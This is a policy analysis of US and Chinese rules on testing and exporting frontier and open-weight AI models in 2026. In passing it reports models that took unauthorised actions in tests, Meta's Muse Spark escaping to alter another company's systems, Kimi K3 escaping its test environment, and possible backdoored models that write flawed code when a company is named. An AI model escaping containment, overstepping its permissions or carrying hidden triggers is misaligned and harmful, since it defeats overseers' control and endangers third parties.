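On 21 May 2026 Trump declined to sign an order on testing frontier models, saying he didn't want to interfere with the American lead over China, PBS reported. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump signed a version with 30 days on 2 June.

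The final text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) requires officials to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose. The partners use their early access to improve the security of essential services.

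The order tests models by capability instead of computing power, so it can cover capable models that would fall below a computing threshold, but developers can't see the whole test in advance. It doesn't mention open weights. It states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence to develop or publish a model.

The government could still use other powers, and the same month it issued an export-control order that took Anthropic's Fable and Mythos offline for nearly three weeks. This was possible because Anthropic ran the models itself. If Anthropic had published the weights, officials could have stopped Anthropic and American cloud companies from offering the models, but thousands of people might already have had copies.

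The government's review was voluntary, but industry executives considered it risky to skip, especially if a safety problem emerged later, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. OpenAI delayed its newest models while the administration finished the framework.

### The August framework

White House officials showed the testing framework to technology companies on 4 August but didn't publish it. Outsiders know about it mostly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either. During the 30-day review, the developer would limit its own employees' access, keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it.

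The White House's AI vetting framework excludes open models, and its text reportedly adds that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) gives a similar account, citing three people familiar with the policy. Ramkumar says the exemption is for open models from American companies, and notes that the framework might not apply to Meta and SpaceX anyway because their models may not be capable enough.

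Officials may not have meant the exemption to last. They told companies at the meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the administration was preparing to include open models once they reached the frontier. The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public couldn't check whether open models had been added.

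Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, accepted that argument in comments to Mitchell but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. The secrecy is also awkward for the developers who seem to benefit from the exemption. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that they were largely absent from the preview. A company spending $100 million on an open-weight model would want to know whether the exemption will still apply when the model is finished.

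### Does the exemption make sense?

One reason to test a model before release is that some mistakes are hard to correct afterwards, especially if its weights are public.

Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of having a dangerous ability that its developer missed, and criminals who find it do $50 million of damage a month. A closed developer notices after two months and withdraws the model, which limits the damage to $100 million. With open weights, the damage continues for two years, until defences can stop it, and reaches $1.2 billion. The expected damage is therefore $2 million for the closed model and $24 million for the open one. A test that catches the ability half the time, and leads the developer to hold the model back, reduces expected damage by $1 million for the closed model and $12 million for the open one. If testing delays release by a month, at a cost of $5 million either way,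 it is worthwhile only for the open model, which is the opposite of what the framework provides.

The result depends on the two models being equally dangerous. Testing the closed model would do more good than testing the open one if the closed model could do more than 12 times as much damage a month. The open model's figure would also fall to almost nothing if criminals could already download an equally capable model. Defenders of the exemption can reasonably say that both conditions favoured them in August, because open-weight models were behind the best closed models and roughly as capable as one another.

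But that is a reason for a capability threshold, which the June order already has. An open-weight model well short of the state of the art wouldn't need a test even without an exemption for openness. The exemption matters only for open-weight models capable enough to meet that threshold, for which a test would be most useful. If WIRED's report is right, the administration came to much the same view within days.

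Another argument for the exemption appears in Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*, which suggests that a safety review would be ineffective because anyone can remove a published model's safeguards. That is true of a review that checks only whether the model refuses dangerous requests. But testers can instead remove the safeguards themselves and measure what the model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

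The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* cites incidents from summer 2026 in which closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions during tests. It argues that these failures call for better containment by the developers and don't justify making every model with downloadable weights wait for federal review. The incidents do concern how companies run their own tests, but if review applied only above a capability threshold, few open-weight models would have to wait for it.

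The administration's main reason was probably competition with China. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants American open-source AI to become a leading choice around the world (Nextgov/FCW, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026). A month's delay would put American developers at a disadvantage if Chinese ones didn't have to wait, and a voluntary American programme was never likely to cover Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen, as a lobbyist told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). This is a good argument against delaying a model that only matches the Chinese ones already available, but it doesn't justify skipping the test on a more capable one.

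MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that the review should cover models whose weights are public, and uses Meta as his example. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, weeks after it began selling access to the model. At the time, it was planning to publish the weights of the next version. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting the newer model from testing merely because outsiders could download it. He adds that the open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

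He is less convincing when he replies that people can also strip the safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. A closed developer can monitor fine-tuning on its own service, and distillation produces a different and usually weaker model.

MacCarthy accepts that tests would have little effect unless the government could ban models that failed them. He thinks a ban enforced through download sites and cloud companies could work, even though some copies would survive. This is plausible for the largest models, because most criminals would have to rent the computers needed to run a model with trillions of parameters. It is much less plausible for a model that fits on a laptop.

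### A safe harbour in exchange for open releases

American AI companies have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors. It would protect them from liability when they work together on security threats, provided they meet certain conditions. Company lawyers are often unwilling to let researchers contact their counterparts at a rival because the law is unclear, according to Just Security, and small start-ups find the legal work even harder to afford.

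The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, proposes giving them this protection if they commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The think tank argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are unpredictable, and that competition between hosting companies would keep prices low.

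The independent evaluation is the proposal's best feature, since it would require a model to be tested before its weights are released. The trade's weakness is that a company would accept only if the antitrust protection were worth more to it than the sales it would lose. Suppose publishing an older model would cost Anthropic $1 billion in revenue, while cooperating under antitrust protection would save it $200 million. Anthropic would turn down the offer, and the public would get neither the model nor the cooperation on security. If that cooperation prevents serious attacks, Congress has a reason to allow it without asking for anything in return.

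The proposal would also do little for companies that already publish their weights. They would face more competition from richer rivals' free models, and they might worry about those rivals being allowed to coordinate against distillation, which many open developers use legitimately. A narrow law could reduce that danger by covering only the sharing of information about attacks and fraud.

Open-weight developers would benefit more than closed developers from protection against lawsuits over what strangers do with modified copies of their models. The argument for this protection is that a developer can't supervise those strangers and might not publish if it had to pay for every crime they committed. But complete protection would remove a reason to consider obvious misuse before release. Congress could protect only developers that had tested the model with its safeguards removed and published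 the results. This would hold developers responsible for the decision to publish, which they control.

A framework discussed in comments from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, would keep developers liable for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour. Liability would matter a great deal because the framework's official evaluators couldn't block a release. But it would do little to deter a small developer, which could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a disaster.

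### One capability test for every model

Several groups want a single standard for open and closed models. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes a mandatory review of any frontier model released in the United States, and defines "frontier" by both amount of training and capability. The Business Software Alliance also recommends combining a high computing threshold with a capability test, so that the rules would cover only models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or advanced cyberattacks.

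Combining the two measures keeps start-ups with small models out of the system. But if a model must exceed 10²⁶ operations before anyone tests it, DeepSeek V3 would have been exempt however dangerous it was. A law could instead cover models that either exceed the computing threshold or do unusually well on a short, cheap test. That would catch efficient and distilled models but place a small burden on many more developers.

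Even a test that applies to both open and closed models, such as the compulsory tests Amodei proposes, could block the release of one model's weights while letting a company sell access to an equally capable model. An open-weight developer might pass by showing that it had removed a dangerous ability, or that comparable models were already public.

The testers would also need enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology discusses a framework in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release, but developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The think tank notes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. A missed deadline would matter less for a closed model, which the developer could withdraw when the results arrived, than for open weights, which can't be recalled once released. CAISI should therefore test open-weight models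 first when it is short of staff.

### Bills before Congress

Two federal bills on frontier models remain formally pending in December 2026. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, has criticised the White House for hiding its own framework. An older bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar developers from deploying models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

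Members of both parties have also drafted a national framework that would temporarily override some state AI laws, the law firm Pillsbury reported in June. SB 53 and RAISE apply to developers of open-weight models. If the national framework overrode them without creating an equivalent federal duty, the main American policy on testing would be the August framework, which reportedly exempts those developers.

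The software industry was still lobbying on 2 December, when the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs among the benefits (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Any bill that the current Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

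## Restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and China's own export controls

US testing rules sort models by size or capability, but some officials and members of Congress also want to restrict models because they come from China. As of December 2026, American companies can still legally download and use Chinese open-weight models. China has meanwhile drafted export controls that would give it more say over which models its companies publish.

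### What a ban could achieve

American officials have raised at least five concerns about Chinese models, and banning US companies from using the models would address some of these concerns much better than others.

One concern is that a developer could train a model to write sound code except when a prompt names a particular company. A buyer whose tests never mentioned that company would miss the flaw. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party warned in a November report that ordinary evaluations may not detect such differences in behaviour. A ban would protect the companies that obeyed it, but they would still have to test whatever model they used instead.

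Another concern is censorship. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, argues that the Communist Party's control of information is built into Chinese models and spreads as people adopt them. A US ban would keep this censorship out of American products but would not protect users elsewhere. Companies can also remove some of it with further training, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025.

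A ban would do most to reduce dependence on a foreign supplier. The committees compare Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. A ban now would prevent a similar expense, but companies would immediately lose a cheap option to avoid a cost that may never arise.

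A ban would be a weak response to distillation. It would punish the accused developers only lightly, because people who download free weights usually pay the developer nothing. Moonshot would mainly lose its hope of a share of American cloud companies' revenue from Kimi K3.

A ban would do least to prevent misuse. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese-made open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, according to public reports that the House committees cite. Barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not have affected that attacker, and it would not affect the Chinese army, which is why Amodei called use by US businesses irrelevant to his main fear.

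### Four dropped attempts and the threats of July 2026

Parts of the Trump administration tried to restrict Chinese models in 2025. Axios, relying on anonymous sources close to the administration, described four attempts:

- The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI developers to its Entity List, a list of organisations to which exports need a licence.
- The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered an advisory that would have discouraged companies from using Chinese models.
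- The White House considered an executive order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four. Some of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by the time Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026.

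K3 revived the idea. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "open source is not open season on American IP". According to Just Security, officials discussed declaring a national emergency to restrict transactions involving Chinese models, banning the models from government systems, and requiring companies to disclose their use. They also considered warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators. Uren thought the administration seemed certain to add some Chinese companies to the Entity List. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration had added none over distillation by mid-October.

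| Instrument | Whom it restricts | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Anyone exporting to a listed developer | Zhipu is on the list; the administration held off adding DeepSeek |
| Security advisory | Nobody directly | Three agencies issued one about distillation in September |
| Liability for hosts | Companies that run Chinese models for customers | Officials dropped the 2025 proposal |
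| Supply-chain rules | Companies that buy or use the technology | Officials dropped the 2025 draft |
| Procurement bans | Government bodies and sometimes their suppliers | Several states had banned DeepSeek from government devices |
| Limits on chips | Chip sellers and data centres | The Commerce Department issued a new rule in November |

### What each instrument would do

The Entity List restricts what Americans send to a company, so Americans can still legally download and use a listed developer's published weights. A listing does make it harder for the developer to buy American technology, and it may scare off cautious customers. Axios's source said that adding Chinese developers to the list would effectively cut off American access to their models, but Zhipu has been listed since January 2025 and has kept publishing models. The House committees report that an American government institute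 judged Zhipu's newest model to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

In June 2026 a panel of several agencies approved blacklisting DeepSeek and a memory-chip maker, along with more than 100 other Chinese firms. But the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Advisories have no legal force, but a bank may stop using a model after a warning because its regulator would ask why the bank had ignored it. The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September was narrower than the one considered in 2025. It concerned distillation campaigns, which the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about.

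Making hosts liable could have had much the same effect as a ban, because no company can guarantee that a model is secure. Customers could still have run the weights themselves or used a foreign host, where American officials would have known even less about what was happening.

The Commerce Department's supply-chain powers come closest to a real ban. The department used them in 2024 to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States. That ban also stopped updates, and antivirus software soon becomes useless without them. A downloaded model keeps working without updates, so the department would have to forbid people to use it and then find out who was still using it.

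Procurement bans are the easiest to justify, since a government can choose its own tools. Texas and New York banned DeepSeek from government devices early in 2025. These bans are simple to enforce against an app but harder against a contractor's product that contains a renamed Chinese model. The House committees' recommendations include a section called "Know What Is Running" and others on building American alternatives and punishing illicit extraction. A ban is not among the main headings.

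The Business Software Alliance took the other side in its December appeal to Congress, arguing that companies in many industries benefit from open-weight models, Dille reported.

### The November rule on chips

Earlier controls limited sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries and use them over the internet. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to close this gap. The rule restricts sales to foreign data centres to stop companies headquartered in China and other countries under US arms embargoes from training advanced models on American chips. Data centres and exporters must check who their customers are and who directly or indirectly controls them.

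The rule also requires new licences for sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk that the chips will be diverted. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to get the licences. The department put the rule in place without first asking for public comment.

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to foreign computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

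Suppose each new Moonshot model is three months behind the closed frontier when it comes out. Just before the next release, the lag would reach nine months if Moonshot releases a model every six months, or 15 months if it releases one every 12. Other open-weight developers could fill the gap, but most of the leading ones are Chinese and face the same rule. The estimate assumes that the rule works perfectly and Moonshot loses all access, but Moonshot could also find more chips in China.

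Unlike a ban on use, the rule affects what Chinese developers can build, including closed models and any they train for the military. It does not affect models that people have already downloaded. It also makes distillation more attractive as a substitute for computing power, so its effect depends partly on American developers' defences against distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes Chinese companies as suddenly facing both the rule and these defences.

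A tighter shortage of computing power could make Chinese developers more open or less so. Cheung and Wang (2026) argue in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China supports open weights partly to make up for this shortage, and a tighter one would strengthen that reason. But a company that can train only one big model a year may be more anxious to earn money from it.

### Enforcing a ban on files that people already have

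A download site can recognise an exact copy of a banned model by its hash, a short code calculated from the whole file. Changing a single weight changes the hash but does not noticeably change how the model behaves. The check therefore misses fine-tuned and compressed versions, though the people who make them are usually not trying to evade it.

Regulators would also have to decide when a modified model stops being Chinese. Cursor built its Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5 and then trained it further. Another company might train an American model on a Chinese model's answers, in which case the new model would contain none of the original weights. A broad definition would cover products whose makers don't know they derive from a Chinese model, while a narrow one would be easy to avoid. The House committees point out that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without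 disclosing its origin, which makes it much harder to trace than a radio on a cell tower.

Despite these difficulties, a ban could work fairly well for the largest models, which most businesses can run only through a cloud company. The same is true of the ban on unsafe models that MacCarthy discusses. Large companies tend to obey the law, so overt commercial use would fall quickly. Small models would be almost impossible to control, as would use by individuals and foreign companies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that, in general, controls work only at the right chokepoints. Chips and large data centres are better chokepoints than model files.

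Just Security suggests that a company whose intellectual property has been stolen should instead ask the International Trade Commission to block imports of the infringing goods. But a federal appeals court ruled in ClearCorrect v. ITC (2015) that the commission's power covers physical goods, not digital data, so it probably would not apply to a downloaded model.

### The free speech objection

A ban on publishing or downloading weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects the right to receive information as well as the right to speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects the source code of encryption programs, because programmers use code to exchange ideas.

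The case for protecting weights as speech is weaker than for source code, because nobody can read an idea from a list of billions of numbers. But researchers publish weights to share their results, and a model's output looks more like ordinary speech. Courts might still accept a ban that targets what the software does rather than any message it carries.

The government's best precedent for restricting Chinese open-weight models is the Supreme Court's decision in January 2025 to uphold a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or leave the US market. The Court relied on the danger that China would collect Americans' data. A model running on an American company's own machines needn't send any data to China, so the government would need evidence of a different danger, such as hidden flaws in the model.

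An emergency order would also have a legal problem, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which officials discussed using, doesn't let the president regulate imports of "informational materials". Federal judges relied on this exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to restrict TikTok. No court has decided whether the exception covers model weights.

The objection is much weaker against procurement bans and limits on chips, which leave private companies free to publish and download what they like.

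### China's mix of openness and control

On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. In the same speech, he called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), though some observers took his remarks on open source as full support for open weights. Nine days before the speech, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release.

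Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, sees an unresolved tension in the speech. Openness has served China well by putting Chinese technology into products around the world and undercutting expensive American models. The government can stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, so it presumably found the risks of K3 and earlier models acceptable.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would change Beijing's mind. Dissidents would need costly hardware to run the best models, and they would still have to reach the public through platforms that check users' identities and monitor their posts. He thinks a cyber threat to China's interests is more likely to change Beijing's position. In August, Cheung and Wang saw a tiered policy emerging, in which developers could publish basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive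 models would stay in China.

### The October proposal

Two months later, on 16 October, the government published a draft with some of these features. In *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, including language models, agents and computing clusters. The model controls target top-ranked models, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

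Companies could not export the banned technologies, which include AI that generates malicious code and keeps changing it. They would need a licence to export restricted technologies, such as AI that helps to find security flaws. In Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), the ministry explained how it would treat different ways of offering a restricted model abroad.

| How a foreign user gets the model | Treatment under the draft |
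|---|---|
| Technology already made public through open-source release or papers | Outside the controls |
| A new open-source release | Automatic licence, almost as soon as the company files |
| Installation on the developer's own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| Other local installation abroad | Needs a licence |
| An API, app, website or online software | Outside the controls |
| A lightweight version on the user's own device | Outside the controls |

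The ministry's test is whether the restricted technology itself moves from China to another country. An API customer doesn't receive the technology, but someone who installs the model does.

An automatic licence hardly delays a release, but it would give officials advance notice of each one, and they could later make approval less automatic. It is unclear how the ban on malicious-code technology would apply to a general model that is very good at writing such code. A strict reading could keep the strongest coding models in China, while a loose one would cover only tools built for attacks. The ministry told reporters that it would remove technologies from the list as they became outdated (Ifeng, 2026), so a restricted model might later be free to export.

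Public comments on the draft proposal closed on 15 November. Its bans and licensing requirements don't apply until the ministries adopt a final version, but a temporary registration rule has applied since 16 October. Companies must register before they transfer or license any of the listed technologies abroad, stating the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value.

DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration by 22 October and gone on to publish and license technology for use abroad, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The claim comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, which was trying to reassure people that China had not turned against openness. Better evidence is that Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model so far, on 4 November, while the registration rule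 was in force. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in her Straits Times column, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the supply of open models but isn't doing so.

### Countries that rely on these models

The draft makes Chinese open-weight models a less certain source of future technology for other countries. *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), by Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, treats the draft as a potential shift in China's long-standing support for open weights that matters to foreign governments and companies.

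As Sharma points out, a country keeps the version it has but depends on the developer for the next one. Suppose a health ministry has built a service for rural clinics on a Chinese model. If China banned new releases, the service would keep running, but the ministry would eventually have to move to another developer's model and test everything again.

Lawfare, a website on law and national security, compares this position with Ethiopia's telephone network, which the country built with a Chinese supplier. Ethiopia needed years and a rival Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. Open weights should leave a country better off, because it can run and modify the model without the supplier's help.

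The draft does not restrict access through APIs and apps, but providers can cut off that access at any time. The automatic licences for new open-source releases are therefore the part of the draft that matters most to countries that want to run models themselves.

American models carry a similar risk. The June 2026 export order required a licence before any foreign person could use Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. Khawam explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time. Another article in Lawfare notes that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day, promising access without borders, and that Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen a day later. The article calls both announcements responses to the order, which may be true of their timing and marketing, but training a large model takes longer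 than a day or two.

On a panel covered in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan said he expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, at least at the margin. Another speaker warned that countries could end up relying on Chinese infrastructure that doesn't work with American systems.

Washington's chip rule could also make it harder for some countries to run any model on their own. Buyers in Brazil and four other countries now need extra licences for advanced chips. A Brazilian city can download Qwen for free, but a local data centre may have to wait for American permission to buy the hardware needed to run the largest versions. Smaller models that run on ordinary hardware avoid that delay, and the Chinese draft does not restrict lightweight versions on users' own devices. That makes them the safest choice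 for a government worried about both Washington and Beijing, though they are less advanced.
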